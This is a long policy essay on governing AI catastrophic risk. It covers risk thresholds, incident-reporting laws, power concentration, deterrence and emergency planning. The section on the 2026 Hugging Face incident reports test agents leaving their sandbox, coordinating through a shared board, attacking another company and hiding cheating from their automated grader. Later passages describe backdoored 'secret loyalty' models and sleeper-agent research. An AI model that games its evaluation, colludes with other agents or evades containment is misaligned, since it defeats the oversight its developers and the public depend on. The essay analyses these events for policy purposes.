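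OpenAI acted on its new classification by delaying Astra and strengthening its internal security. It then released the model in stages and restricted the model's most powerful cyber abilities to a small group. On the evidence outsiders have, the commitment worked roughly as intended, though OpenAI still decided for itself which level the model had reached and whether the safeguards were sufficient. The speed of progress is also worrying. A hospital or government that began a 12-month programme of protection when the first High model appeared would still have had five months of work left when the first Critical model arrived.

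Companies can also fail to notice that they are approaching a threshold. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) criticises frameworks that judge a new model by how much it adds to what existing AI can already do. If each model is 10% more useful to criminals than the last, none looks much worse than its predecessor, but after ten such increases the models are about 2.6 times as useful to criminals. Comparing each model with what people could do without AI would avoid this problem.

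A developer can also change the wording of a threshold. In April 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that on a very literal reading of its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, "many models already" give significant help. It thought the wording didn't match the intended risk and said it would probably revise the threshold. That may be right, since a badly written threshold can trigger burdensome measures for no good reason. But a company under pressure to release a model can make the same argument about a well-written threshold, so somebody other than the developer should have a say in the change.

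*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* argues that if someone had written commitments in 2020, deceptive or misaligned behaviour would probably have been one of the triggers. Models have since shown such behaviour, so the essay argues that companies should pause now, as if they had made that commitment. This is a useful check on whether standards have slipped, but a rule written in 2020 could easily have been a bad one. Karnofsky expected many early tests and safeguards to look ill-conceived within a year or two.

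Anterola and colleagues want a common minimum that outsiders can audit. For cyberattacks, they would base it on expected harm, the number of attempts multiplied by the chance of success and the damage from each success. They estimate that public access to leading AI could add about $68 billion a year in harm, while restricting access to trusted users would reduce that to less than $1 billion on their central assumptions. Many of the inputs are their own guesses, so the totals are only illustrative. The estimates still suggest that a threshold should take account of who can use a model as well as what it can do.

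### The warning shot at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI reduced its usual safeguards to test how well its models could exploit software flaws. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways to leave one another messages on a shared board, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, identified about 1,200 agents on the board and found that about 700 joined the attack, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

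The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also got into OpenAI's systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool.

The agents had already found a way to produce the answers to the test, but they tried to keep the automated marker from detecting that they had cheated. METR and Redwood concluded that most of the agents' effort went into this, and that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the marker worked. The attack gained them nothing, because OpenAI's version of the marker didn't check for such cheating.

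OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the incident a "warning shot" for the company and for the world. The description fits well because the damage was limited and the incident showed that agents could work together to attack another company without anyone telling them to. It didn't show that they would resist people who tried to stop them.

The first signs had appeared two months earlier, on 12 May, when an agent left a note asking other agents for a missing file. After that, people at OpenAI had several chances to see what was happening.

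| When | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, which staff traced to the agents | On-call staff decided the test could continue |
| 4–8 July | The agents' activity made an internal service fail | The security team rebuilt it and closed some gaps, and testing resumed |
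| 19 July | A tool flagged unusual use of credentials | OpenAI began stopping the tests and investigating |

People noticed the danger several times, but those who saw the agents' messages either didn't understand what they meant or didn't get the information to anyone who could have acted on it. In July, the security team treated the outage as a security incident and removed exposed credentials, but the leaders of the response didn't know that the agents had been exchanging messages. The repair happened to erase the agents' message board, but they had a new one by 8 July.

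Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken in. The next day, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI did not find that its agents were responsible until 20 July, about a week after the worst of the attack. It has since acknowledged that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

In these failures, the agents' reasoning was available in plain language and employees of the company already knew about the problem, but the information didn't reach the right people in time. A lack of evidence had little to do with it, whereas the evidence dilemma assumes that policymakers are waiting for researchers to learn something.

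### Who responded, and how fast

OpenAI acted first, admitting responsibility on 21 July, the day after it made the connection. It also locked away the model mainly responsible and delayed some of its most advanced training. In a technical report published on 26 August, it blamed a failure of alignment as much as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. The investigators found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting round their restrictions, so the company had partly taught them the behaviour.

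The outside investigation was fast and unusually open for the industry. METR and Redwood received about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning, and published 91 pages on the same day as OpenAI. But OpenAI had requested the investigation and limited it to 7–13 July, so it left out the missed signs of May and June, for which readers have to rely on OpenAI's own account. Forlini also points out that the company hasn't published the instructions it gave the agents.

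The incident seems to have brought others to light. In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta said that their models had hacked real systems during testing. Axios reports that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in late August and that other states asked it to preserve documents. These inquiries can establish facts and may lead to penalties, but they don't by themselves make future tests safer.

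OpenAI did pause training, but only briefly. It stopped one type of training for two weeks and restarted its largest planned run on 28 August. In September it reported that another agent had got round limits on internet access during training, and it paused again. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Shelving a finished product is expensive, so this is the best evidence that the incident changed how the company behaves. By November, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra to the public. That may have been right if the newer model was safer, but outsiders can't independently verify whether OpenAI waited long enough.

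Governments were slower and asked for less. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. Nobody can enforce the accord in court.

European leaders took up the subject on 13 November, nearly four months after OpenAI's admission, when Hinton spoke to them at an informal meeting in Dublin. He urged them to lead on global regulation. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said afterwards that he had described "enormous risks", and that the leaders had discussed testing AI before release, as companies do with medicines. The Irish premier, Micheál Martin, concluded that safety has to start when companies design AI. LBC's *AI should be for benefit rather than ‘ruination’ of mankind* reports no new decision, though such meetings rarely produce one.

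Hinton's own views had changed shortly before. He used to say that AI might become smarter than people within ten years, but then he heard Christiano's lectures in Toronto, which suggested it could happen within 18 months. He called this "terrifying" and said he would tell the leaders, according to Știrile ProTV's *„Nașul inteligenței artificiale” avertizează*. Christiano's evidence included the Hugging Face break-in. So even someone who had warned about AI for years seems to have needed a colleague to explain how urgent the evidence was. A warning shot may be most useful as evidence for people who are already making an argument, and persuading others that way takes longer than reacting to an alarm.

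### Laws that make companies report incidents

When companies must report incidents, officials don't have to depend on a victim noticing an attack and announcing it. Since January 2026, California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, has given developers 15 days to tell the state about a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, will allow 72 hours. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents without undue delay.

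Anterola and colleagues hope that such reports will replace some of the guesswork in estimates of harm. But the laws leave a gap in early warning. In California, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, and the Hugging Face break-in hurt nobody. Another clause covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. California and New York define catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Lawyers could argue about whether tampering with a test's records qualifies, but the note on 12 May and the alert on 27 June almost certainly didn't.

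The European definition of a serious incident also centres on harm that has already happened, such as a death or serious damage to property. Such rules help a regulator learn what went wrong, but anyone who plans to wait for a warning also needs reports of near misses. In American aviation, pilots can report these confidentially to a system run by NASA, and the regulator usually waives penalties for unintentional mistakes. A similar system for AI would produce many trivial reports that staff would need time to sort through. But it would also let an official notice if agents at three companies had started leaving one another messages, which each company alone might consider unimportant.

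### Would a smaller warning have been enough?

The smaller warnings in May and June did not lead OpenAI to stop the tests, even though it knows the most about these models. It began stopping them only on 19 July, after an alert about its own systems, when the agents had already broken into Hugging Face. That attack led governments to ask questions and sign a voluntary accord, but it did not quickly lead to new binding limits on AI development.

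People who prefer to wait for evidence can fairly answer that the incident ended well. Nobody was hurt, and OpenAI disclosed the incident promptly once it understood what had happened and now watches its agents' reasoning more closely. On this view, people learned from a small accident before a large one, as they have with other technologies. The company is more likely to stop a test the next time it gets an alert like the one on 27 June, particularly if it has rehearsed what to do.

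That is a good reason to expect better responses to similar incidents inside AI companies, where a manager can stop a test within hours, but a much weaker reason to delay protections that take a long time to put in place. A government that had started a 12-month measure in response to the break-in would have been a third of the way through after four months, but by then most governments had yet to choose a measure. The July agents also left a readable record of their plans and didn't try to stop people from shutting them down. If more capable agents did try to prevent shutdown, the only useful warnings would be like those in May and June, which nobody outside OpenAI knew about until August.

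## When guarding against rogue AI makes concentrated power more likely

A government that doesn't wait for a clearer warning might let only a few licensed companies train the strongest models, keep those models from the public and give officials the power to shut down data centres. A rogue AI system would then have fewer places to start or hide. But a small number of people would control the country's most powerful technology, and everyone else would find it harder to learn what they were doing with it. How much this matters depends on whether AI could help a few people escape the checks on their power.

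### How AI could upset a balance of power

Chan and colleagues argue that checks on power, such as courts, opposition parties and foreign armies, work only while nobody can vastly out-think and outmanoeuvre everyone else, and that an intelligence explosion could give someone that ability.

One way is for a modest lead to become decisive. If two economies grow at the same steady rate, the larger one stays ahead by the same proportion. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives a toy example in which growth itself speeds up, so that an economy's size at time t is e^(t²). If country A is one period ahead of country B on the same path, the ratio between them is:

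e^((t+1)² − t²) = e^(2t+1)

A starts out about 2.7 times as large as B. After one period it is 20 times as large, and after two periods about 150 times.

No country has ever grown like that, but countries have turned temporary leads into lasting ones. Russia expanded its territory about 50-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly because of its better military technology, and it still draws much of its power from that land.

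Rivals might catch up before a lead becomes decisive. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that open models trail the best closed ones by about four months. But if research ran ten times as fast and the gap stayed at four months, the leader would be ahead by more than three years of progress at today's pace. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) also doubt that the leader could dominate everyone else. Rivals could disrupt its work with cyberattacks, and a very fast intelligence explosion would make it more likely that nobody controls the leading AI.

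A would-be ruler also needs people to carry out orders. In March 1920, soldiers seized Berlin and declared Wolfgang Kapp chancellor. Civil servants refused to work for him, a general strike shut down the city, and the coup collapsed within days. During the August 1991 coup attempt in Moscow, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and that attempt also failed.

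AI systems could do the work of civil servants and soldiers, and strikes would have little effect if factories were automated. Boaz Barak (2026), in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, imagines a tax agency staffed by AI systems that would never leak, blow the whistle or resign if told to target the government's opponents. Nobody has yet replaced a civil service or an army with AI, so this part of the argument is conjecture.

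MacAskill and Moorhouse think even a company could build an automated army from scratch if robots became cheap and profitable enough. On their rough figures, a robot that costs $100,000 to buy and $25,000 a year to maintain, and earns $250,000 a year, pays for itself in under six months, so a company could double its number of robots twice a year. A company building an army this way looks less plausible than a coup from inside a government, because the state would have time to notice the factories.

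Insiders might also have access to AI that nobody else knows about. They could use it to plan a coup, or to work out how to persuade particular judges and generals. J. Edgar Hoover, who ran the FBI for decades, gained this kind of influence by keeping secret files on politicians' private lives. Any further influence from AI is conjecture, since nobody has shown that it could reliably change a particular general's mind.

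In their 2025 work on AI-enabled coups, which Chan and colleagues cite, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar also warn about secret loyalties. A developer could train a model to obey its customers in every test but serve one person when it matters. The army might buy that model and use it to run drones for years before anyone found out. In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic demonstrated part of this by training a model to write secure code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when the year was 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour. That model was far from being able to carry out a coup, but the experiment shows why an army can't rely on ordinary testing.

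A coup wouldn't need all of these advantages. A president with a loyal automated police force could ignore an election without a lead over foreign powers.

### Control or distribution

People who fear rogue AI or misuse tend to want fewer developers, restricted access and more secrecy. If only three companies can train the strongest models, inspectors have only three to watch, and thieves have fewer places to steal from. By contrast, those who fear power concentration tend to want many developers, wide access and openness, so that no one group has abilities that others can't match or detect. In the survey by Saeri and colleagues, experts rated the risks from misalignment and power centralization about the same, so a government can't easily settle the conflict by ignoring one of them.

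Barak, a computer scientist who works at Harvard and OpenAI, describes a choice between control and distribution and thinks either extreme would end badly. He would limit restrictions to specific risks that people can measure. In cyber security, he favours wide access because he expects AI to help defenders more in the long run. It can, for example, install patches and monitor the network for a hospital that can't afford security staff. For biological weapons, he is less sure whether attackers or defenders gain more. He accepts that models should refuse some requests, but only to allow time for better vaccines and for screening DNA orders, since open models keep improving.

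He also thinks that companies can offer powerful models to the public if they monitor how people use them. A North Korean intelligence officer might try an American model if the only risk were a refusal, but he would be much more reluctant if using it could expose his whole operation.

Barak adds that if a model is reliable enough for national security or for building its own successor, its developer should be able to make it safe enough for the public. This argument is less convincing, because a military system may have a few thousand vetted users while a public one could have a billion, and a single successful misuse might be enough to start a pandemic. Barak accepts that the two settings differ, but he thinks failures are more likely to go unnoticed when a model isn't public. The Hugging Face break-in supports him, since it began in an internal test and the early signs stayed inside OpenAI.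 His conclusion also suits his employer, which sells access to its models.

Wide access to AI models is a limited check on power, because people also need computers to run them. A government that can run ten million copies of a model can do far more with it than a newspaper that can run ten. Openness about what governments and companies do with AI may therefore protect the public more than access to the same model would.

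### Watching everyone

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nick Bostrom, 2019) makes an extreme version of the case for control. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (both helpful and harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons turned out to need rare materials and large factories, but Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made one by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

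If a billion people could make a weapon capable of devastating civilisation and only one in a hundred million wanted to use it, ten people would try. Ordinary policing wouldn't be enough, because it mostly catches people afterwards. Bostrom suggests that surviving such a technology could require policing that stops nearly every attempt, and global governance strong enough to prevent any country from opting out. In his example of such policing, everyone wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones, and AI screens what they record for suspicious behaviour. He doesn't recommend introducing this system now, and he recognises that it could support a tyranny.

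Critics of surveillance on this scale think the tyranny may be the greater danger. The economist Bryan Caplan made this case in 2008, before Bostrom's paper. He argued that past totalitarian states weakened partly because new leaders lost faith in the system and partly because people could see that life was better elsewhere. Under a totalitarian world government, people would have no other country to compare with their own. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that the same surveillance could catch terrorists, coup plotters and peaceful dissidents, and that whoever controls the system decides which of them to look for.

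The evidence is also stronger for the danger of surveillance abuse. Governments have often abused surveillance, as when the FBI bugged Martin Luther King's hotel rooms, but nobody knows whether there is a "black ball", Bostrom's term for a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. A supporter of Bostrom's view could reply that a surveillance system takes a long time to build, so a government that waits for the black ball will be too late. But even if officials build the system and leave it switched off, a later ruler could switch it on.

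Governments can get some of the protection by monitoring dangerous materials instead of people. For example, checking every order for synthetic DNA reveals very little about most citizens. Barak suggests that AI could also monitor how people use AI models, with strict rules on what it may report and no human access to the conversations. That would be much better than letting officials read everything, but a later government could use a software update to change the rules from "report attempts to build a pathogen" to "report attempts to organise a protest".

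### When a state fears its rival's lead

Countries face a similar problem. If either China or the United States expected the other to gain a decisive lead in AI, it might attack while it still could. Governments have thought this way before. The US government seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, and the Stuxnet computer worm later damaged Iran's centrifuges.

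Measures against rogue AI could increase this fear. Barak describes a scenario in which terrorists use AI in an attack and the US government responds by withdrawing all new models from general use, so that only the companies and the security services still have the best systems. Rumours spread about what those systems can do, and China starts a secret programme of its own. Eventually one side believes it has a large but temporary advantage and is tempted to strike first.

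Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that states can keep the peace by threatening attack. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tries to build superintelligence, its rivals have reason to stop it whether or not it can control the result, because a rogue superintelligence and one controlled by an enemy would both threaten their survival. Each state knows that the others would sabotage its project, so none makes the attempt.

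The sabotage would start small and escalate only if it failed:

1. Spies find out what the rival is building.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly damage the training run, so that the model turns out worse than expected.
3. Hackers openly attack the data centre's cooling or power supply.
4. Missiles destroy the data centre.
5. The attacker threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues believe the great powers are already in roughly this situation. Nobody can currently protect a data centre above ground from hypersonic missiles. Building one deep underground could take three to five times as long and bring the cost to several hundred billion dollars. To keep the standoff stable, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make clear in advance how they would respond, put large data centres far from cities, and allow inspections that distinguish a bid for superintelligence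 from an ordinary chatbot service.

The main objection is that the threat could lead to war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that AI may help companies find and fix their own security flaws until hackers and saboteurs can no longer do enough damage, which would leave missiles as the only threat. A state could also fire them at a building where it mistakenly believed its rival was training a powerful model. A large data centre is fairly easy to find today, but better algorithms and chips will eventually let developers train dangerous models without one.

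The proposal itself causes part of this problem. Hendrycks and colleagues also want AI companies to have much better security, so that terrorists can't steal their models. This security may not stop a foreign intelligence service, but it will make sabotage harder, and states can avoid using the missiles only if sabotage works.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't reject deterrence altogether, because a race to build AGI could also end in nuclear war and they can't tell which risk is greater. They would rather change what states expect to gain from racing. In the usual argument, a state gets 4 points if it races alone, 3 if both sides hold back, 2 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. Racing is then the better choice whatever the rival does. They think victory is worth less than this and a race is more dangerous, so they lower the 4 to 3 and the 2 to 1. A state then gains nothing by racing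 against a rival that holds back, though it should still race against one that doesn't. The numbers only rank the outcomes, but on this ranking inspections matter a great deal, because neither government has a reason to race if each can see that the other is holding back.

MAIM would also do little to protect people from their own government. Foreign powers might sabotage a project that threatened them, but they would have much less reason to stop a ruler from using weaker AI to control his own citizens.

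### What each measure does to both dangers

The table gives the likely direction of each effect. The size depends on how a government designs the measure.

| Measure | Rogue AI and misuse | Power concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing of the strongest models | Less likely, because careless developers can't train them | More likely, because there are fewer rivals and officials can favour one company |
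| Restricted model access | Less likely, because fewer people can misuse the model | More likely, because insiders have abilities that others lack |
| Shutdown powers | Less likely to cause lasting harm, because officials can stop a system that escapes | More likely, because officials can also switch off their opponents' AI |
| Embedded auditors | Less likely, because outsiders can see early signs of trouble | Less likely, because it is harder to use AI in secret |
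| Whistleblower protection | Less likely, because staff can report dangers that managers ignore | Less likely, because staff can report a planned abuse of power |
| Open release | More likely, because nobody can recall the model or enforce its safeguards | Somewhat less likely, because more people can use it, if they have the computers |

Auditors and whistleblowers help guard against both rogue AI and concentrated power, because secrecy makes both worse. An auditor with access to the agents' messages at OpenAI in May might have raised the alarm two months before the break-in. The same auditor might also notice a chief executive using an unreleased model to influence an election.

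Auditors need independence from the government as well as from the company. If they report only to the president, nobody else gets their detailed view of the strongest AI in the country. If the company can stop them from publishing, as METR researchers found at Anthropic, the public learns little. It would be safer for them to report to a legislature and a court too.

Whistleblower laws also have gaps. California's SB 53 protects some employees who report a catastrophic danger, but it defines catastrophe narrowly and may not protect someone who finds that a model is secretly loyal to the company's founder. These laws work only while a company has human staff who understand what it is doing, and there will be fewer of them as AI systems take over the research.

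Testing models for hidden loyalties would also reduce both dangers. A model that secretly serves its developer and a model that secretly pursues its own goal both behave well until they have an opportunity to act, so many of the same methods could expose them. Concentrated power can also make rogue AI more dangerous, because a ruler who has replaced his soldiers with AI systems has nobody left to help him if the systems stop obeying.

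It is less clear whether developers should train AI systems to refuse to help with a coup. Barak thinks relying on such refusals would be a mistake. A model in a classified setting knows very little about outside events, so it often can't tell whether an order is part of a plot. He also doesn't want AI systems to decide for themselves when to leak government secrets. But a model can refuse a plainly illegal order, such as an order to fire on a parliament, without being free to leak anything. Training models to do this seems worthwhile as long as people don't treat it as the main defence.

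Barak would put more effort into giving courts, legislators and journalists strong AI systems of their own. Wrongdoers can hand over more documents than a human investigator can read, but an AI system could read them all. He notes that the US executive branch has adopted AI much faster than Congress and the courts, which are supposed to check its power.

A pause in AI development would give safety researchers more time, but Barak warns that it could also protect the leading companies from competition, much as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty favoured the countries that already had nuclear weapons. Enforcing a pause might also require very intrusive inspections. He was pleasantly surprised that *AI 2040: Plan A*, a proposal by the AI Futures Project, calls for complete openness about research and wide use of AI, because it shows that slowing development doesn't require secrecy.

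### Limits on emergency powers

The power to shut down AI systems is the hardest case. If an AI system escapes, officials may have only hours to act, so they can't wait for a trial or a vote. But they could use the same power to shut down a newspaper's AI system the night before an election.

One solution is to let officials act first and justify themselves soon afterwards. For example, a law could let an agency order a data centre to stop a particular system at once. The agency would have to defend the order before a judge within three days, and the order would lapse after 30 days unless the legislature renewed it. If officials were wrong, the company would lose a few days' work, which is far less harmful than losing control of an AI system.

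Expiry dates on emergency powers work only if somebody independent decides whether to renew them. Germany's Enabling Act of 1933, which let Hitler's government make laws without parliament, was due to expire after four years. By then Hitler controlled the parliament, which renewed the act. Renewal can also become a habit in a democracy. Jimmy Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in 1979, and American presidents extended it every year for more than four decades. It would help to require a fresh vote with a larger majority each time, so that the powers end if nobody acts.

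The law should also separate the power to stop an AI system from the power to use it. Officials can shut down a rogue model without obtaining its weights, the numbers that make it work, or running it on government computers. If they can also take it over, they could use an emergency to acquire the strongest AI in the country. To make favouritism harder, the law should set the same published trigger for every company and require officials to explain any exemption to the court.

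A judge can't properly review a shutdown order without understanding the technical evidence, and the agency that gave the order may be the only body that has that evidence. Auditors already inside the company could tell the court what the system had been doing. A government that wants safe emergency powers therefore has to put the auditors in place before an emergency.

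## Does planning for extreme scenarios work?

Auditors are one of many protections a government would need before an AI emergency, and it can't afford all of them. It could rank the dangers and prepare for the highest-ranked ones, or it could look for abilities that would help in many kinds of emergency. Either way, a plan is useful only if somebody pays for it, practises it and fixes the problems that practice reveals.

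### Two ways to choose

Most governments rank threats by their estimated likelihood and impact, then prepare for the ones that score highest. This works well for flooding on a river with a century of records, but experts disagree about the probabilities of AI threats by enough to change the ranking.

Suppose a government can afford only one of three measures, and officials score how much each would help in four possible crises. The scores are made up, and a negative score means the measure makes things worse.

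| Measure | Escaped AI model | Engineered pathogen | Cyberattack on banks | Ruler seizes power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine factory | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Power to shut down data centres | 8 | 0 | 3 | −4 |
| Crisis coordination team | 5 | 5 | 6 | 1 |

If officials give the pathogen a 60% chance of being the next crisis, and the others 20%, 15% and 5% in the order of the table, the vaccine factory has the highest average score, 5.4 against 4.95 for the team. If they give the pathogen 40% and the others 30%, 20% and 10%, the team scores higher than the factory, 4.8 against 3.6. Nobody knows enough to tell which set of probabilities is right, but officials don't need probabilities to see that the team does some good in all four crises.

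Robust decision making, a method that RAND researchers developed in the early 2000s, builds on this idea:

1. Planners start with a possible plan, such as building the vaccine factory.
2. They test it against many futures, including unlikely ones.
3. They work out what the futures in which it fails have in common.
4. They change the plan and test it again.
5. They agree on signposts, events that would show which future is arriving, and revise the plan when one appears.

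Capability-based planning applies similar reasoning to what a government must be able to do, such as trace an attack or close a port. American defence planners have used it for decades, but Mengesha and colleagues argue that nobody has seriously applied it to AI.

However, a measure that helps a little in every crisis may not be enough in any of them. If an escaped model is the danger that could end civilisation, a team that scores 5 may be a poor substitute for a power that scores 8.

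### From scenarios to a list of capabilities

The pilot that Mengesha and colleagues published in August 2026 covers four classes of threat: loss of control, power concentration, AI-enabled biological attacks, and AI-enabled cyberattacks. For each class, the team chose three features that a scenario either has or lacks. For loss of control, these were whether only a few people have access to the AI, whether the harm is tangible, and whether the AI has been improving itself.

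Three yes-or-no features can combine in eight ways, so four classes allow up to 32 scenarios. The paper gives both 28 and 29 as the number in the team's library. This method makes planners look for cases they might otherwise overlook, such as a legal, unintended concentration of power. If several scenarios fitted one combination, the team chose the most severe.

The team then listed 65 capabilities, each made up of an action and a target. "Contain × deployment", for example, is the ability to cut off an AI system that people are already using. Raters ask five questions about each capability in each scenario:

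- Does the scenario create a need for it?
- Could a competent government improvise it in time?
- Would the response fail without it because nothing could replace it?
- How much would it help, from making no difference to changing the course of the crisis?
- How much harm would it do, from financial and operating costs to damage that lasts for years?

The first three questions have yes-or-no answers, and the last two use a three-point scale. The answers depend on timing. For example, an order to a cloud provider is useless before a model escapes and may be too late once the model has copied itself to a dozen countries. Raters therefore move through the scenario to the first moment when the need exists, a well-meaning government would know to act, and the action would still reach its target. They judge the benefit and harm at that moment.

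A government can then apply whichever decision rule suits its priorities.

| Rule | A capability counts in a scenario if |
|---|---|
| No-regret | It helps and does no severe harm |
| Decisive-only | It changes the course of the crisis and does no severe harm |
| Do-no-harm | It helps and costs only money and effort |
| Load-bearing | It helps and nothing could replace it |
| Worst-case | It helps, nothing could replace it, and the scenario is existential |

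Capabilities that count in the largest share of scenarios rank first. Officials who disagree about how cautious to be can apply all five rules to the same ratings and see whether the order changes.

### What the pilot found

The two coordination abilities, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries, ranked at or near the top under almost every rule. If that result holds up, a government can start on coordination before it settles its attitude to risk. Mengesha and colleagues recommend two low-cost steps, naming a lead agency for each type of crisis and checking which contacts officials already have in AI companies and allied governments.

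The results were very different under the decisive-only rule. Mobilising institutions was decisive in only one of 28 scenarios (4%), while cutting off a deployed AI system was decisive in 32%, more than any other capability. Even if a lead agency can bring everyone together quickly, somebody still needs the power to switch the system off.

Loss of control was the most demanding threat, with some scenarios needing 12 of the 13 rated capabilities at once. If each of the 12 had an independent 90% chance of being ready, a government would have only about a 28% chance of having them all (0.9^12). Biological scenarios needed far fewer, so a government could make useful progress on them one capability at a time.

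The team also looked for capabilities that only the worst cases require. Nine of the 13 were also useful in global catastrophes that were not existential. The other four were for containing computing power, models, deployed systems and infrastructure. Preparing for the very worst outcomes might therefore require only a few powers beyond those a government needs anyway, though those few are among the easiest for officials to abuse.

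This result doesn't fit easily with the 32% figure, which amounts to about nine scenarios, because the team classed only seven scenarios in the library as existential. The team hadn't rated the severity of its cyber scenarios, and some national emergencies may also call for containment, so containment is probably useful in more than the worst cases.

These findings are provisional because the team rated only 13 of the capabilities and did the rating itself. Rating the whole list against 28 scenarios would mean judging 1,820 pairs, with up to five questions for each. Different researchers might have chosen different scenarios, and treating every scenario equally gives more weight to the most common type in the library. The ratings also don't show how much a government should spend or when it should start.

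Britain already has a suitable process for planning for extreme AI scenarios, the National Capabilities Assessment. The 2026 assessment covered all 23 of the country's emergency response capabilities, and for the first time a separate team tried to find faults in the results. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the process still lacks a set of AI scenarios and a department responsible for working out what those scenarios require.

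### Pairing scenario writers with insurers

A finance minister who has to choose between AI containment and flood barriers will eventually want some idea of the odds. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, propose a way to estimate them for disasters that have never happened. Nobody can price a disaster that nobody has described, so they would pair people who write scenarios with insurers:

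1. A team writes a detailed account of a disaster, including who does what and where somebody could have stopped it.
2. Insurers, working separately, estimate its probability and cost.
3. An agency combines these estimates with those for disasters that have already occurred, then publishes the account and the figures.
4. The team writes another scenario, and the process starts again.

American insurers already do part of this kind of planning for terrorism. In one official scenario, a car bomb containing radioactive caesium explodes at a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 on a Tuesday morning. The government specified the amount of explosive and the direction of the wind, then asked insurers to estimate their losses from property damage, closed businesses and injured workers, but not the likelihood of the attack.

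The calculation multiplies each scenario's annual probability by its cost and adds the results. With made-up numbers, a 1% chance of a $50 billion disaster and a 0.1% chance of a $2 trillion one give:

0.01 × $50 billion + 0.001 × $2 trillion = $2.5 billion a year

An analyst who considers only past disasters will miss most of the imagined risk. If the analyst notices a share π of it anyway, the estimate will be too low by a fraction 1 − π. In this example, an analyst who noticed a fifth of the risk would underestimate it by $2 billion a year.

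Carpenter and colleagues allow for mistakes by the insurers, but their model assumes that these average out to zero, which seems optimistic for AI. The insurers in the Atlanta case know where the buildings are and how wind carries dust, but they have no similar knowledge of how an AI system might take over a power grid. If they all misunderstand this in the same way, adding more scenarios will only repeat the error.

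Detail makes costs easier to estimate, but the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found that it can also make an event seem more likely, even though every added detail makes the exact story less likely. Carpenter and colleagues want to keep the writers and insurers independent, so that the people who invent a story don't judge it, which should help. The process could also calm exaggerated fears, because someone who predicts a catastrophe has to write down the steps, and an insurer can then point to the one that seems least plausible.

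### The Robot Insurgency

Written scenarios can't show how officials would behave under pressure. To explore that, Smith and colleagues ran RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. Each two-hour session had between 11 and 14 players, who needed no preparation. Current or former government officials filled 17 of the 50 places, and analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled the rest. Everyone in one session had government experience, while another session consisted mostly of junior analysts.

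The players had to advise the president while acting as members of the National Security Council's senior committee. They first learned that a huge cyberattack had struck vehicles, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was responsible. A week later in the scenario, they learned that AI agents acting on their own had carried out the attack. The agents had spread around the world and begun taking over factories, and nobody knew their goals.

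The players' advice depended on whom they blamed. If they blamed China, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to deter a move against Taiwan. If they blamed a rogue AI, they wanted China's help to lock down networks immediately. They couldn't easily deter China and seek its help at the same time. Some measures made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that the attackers might control and strengthening the defences of military communications.

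The players wanted to shut down the most dangerous machines but found they had no list of them and no quick way to reach the companies that ran them, some of which might be foreign. One group realised that the AI could have compromised the phones and networks they needed to organise a response. Two groups discussed what to tell the public and couldn't agree on whether civilians should destroy machines themselves.

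The emphasis on finding the culprit is partly a result of the organisers hiding the attacker's identity. But the Hugging Face break-in a year later gave that emphasis some support, because OpenAI took four days after the announcement to establish that its own agents were responsible. In a deadly attack, that would be long enough for a government to retaliate against the wrong country.

In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games*, Arnold, Doll and colleagues (2026) found similar problems in seven RAND games played between June 2025 and April 2026. These games used a different scenario, in which China stirred up American anger about AI and lost jobs, then attacked AI facilities. Players again struggled to decide who was responsible in time to respond. They also noticed that state and local officials might face the trouble first, without a clear channel to the federal government.

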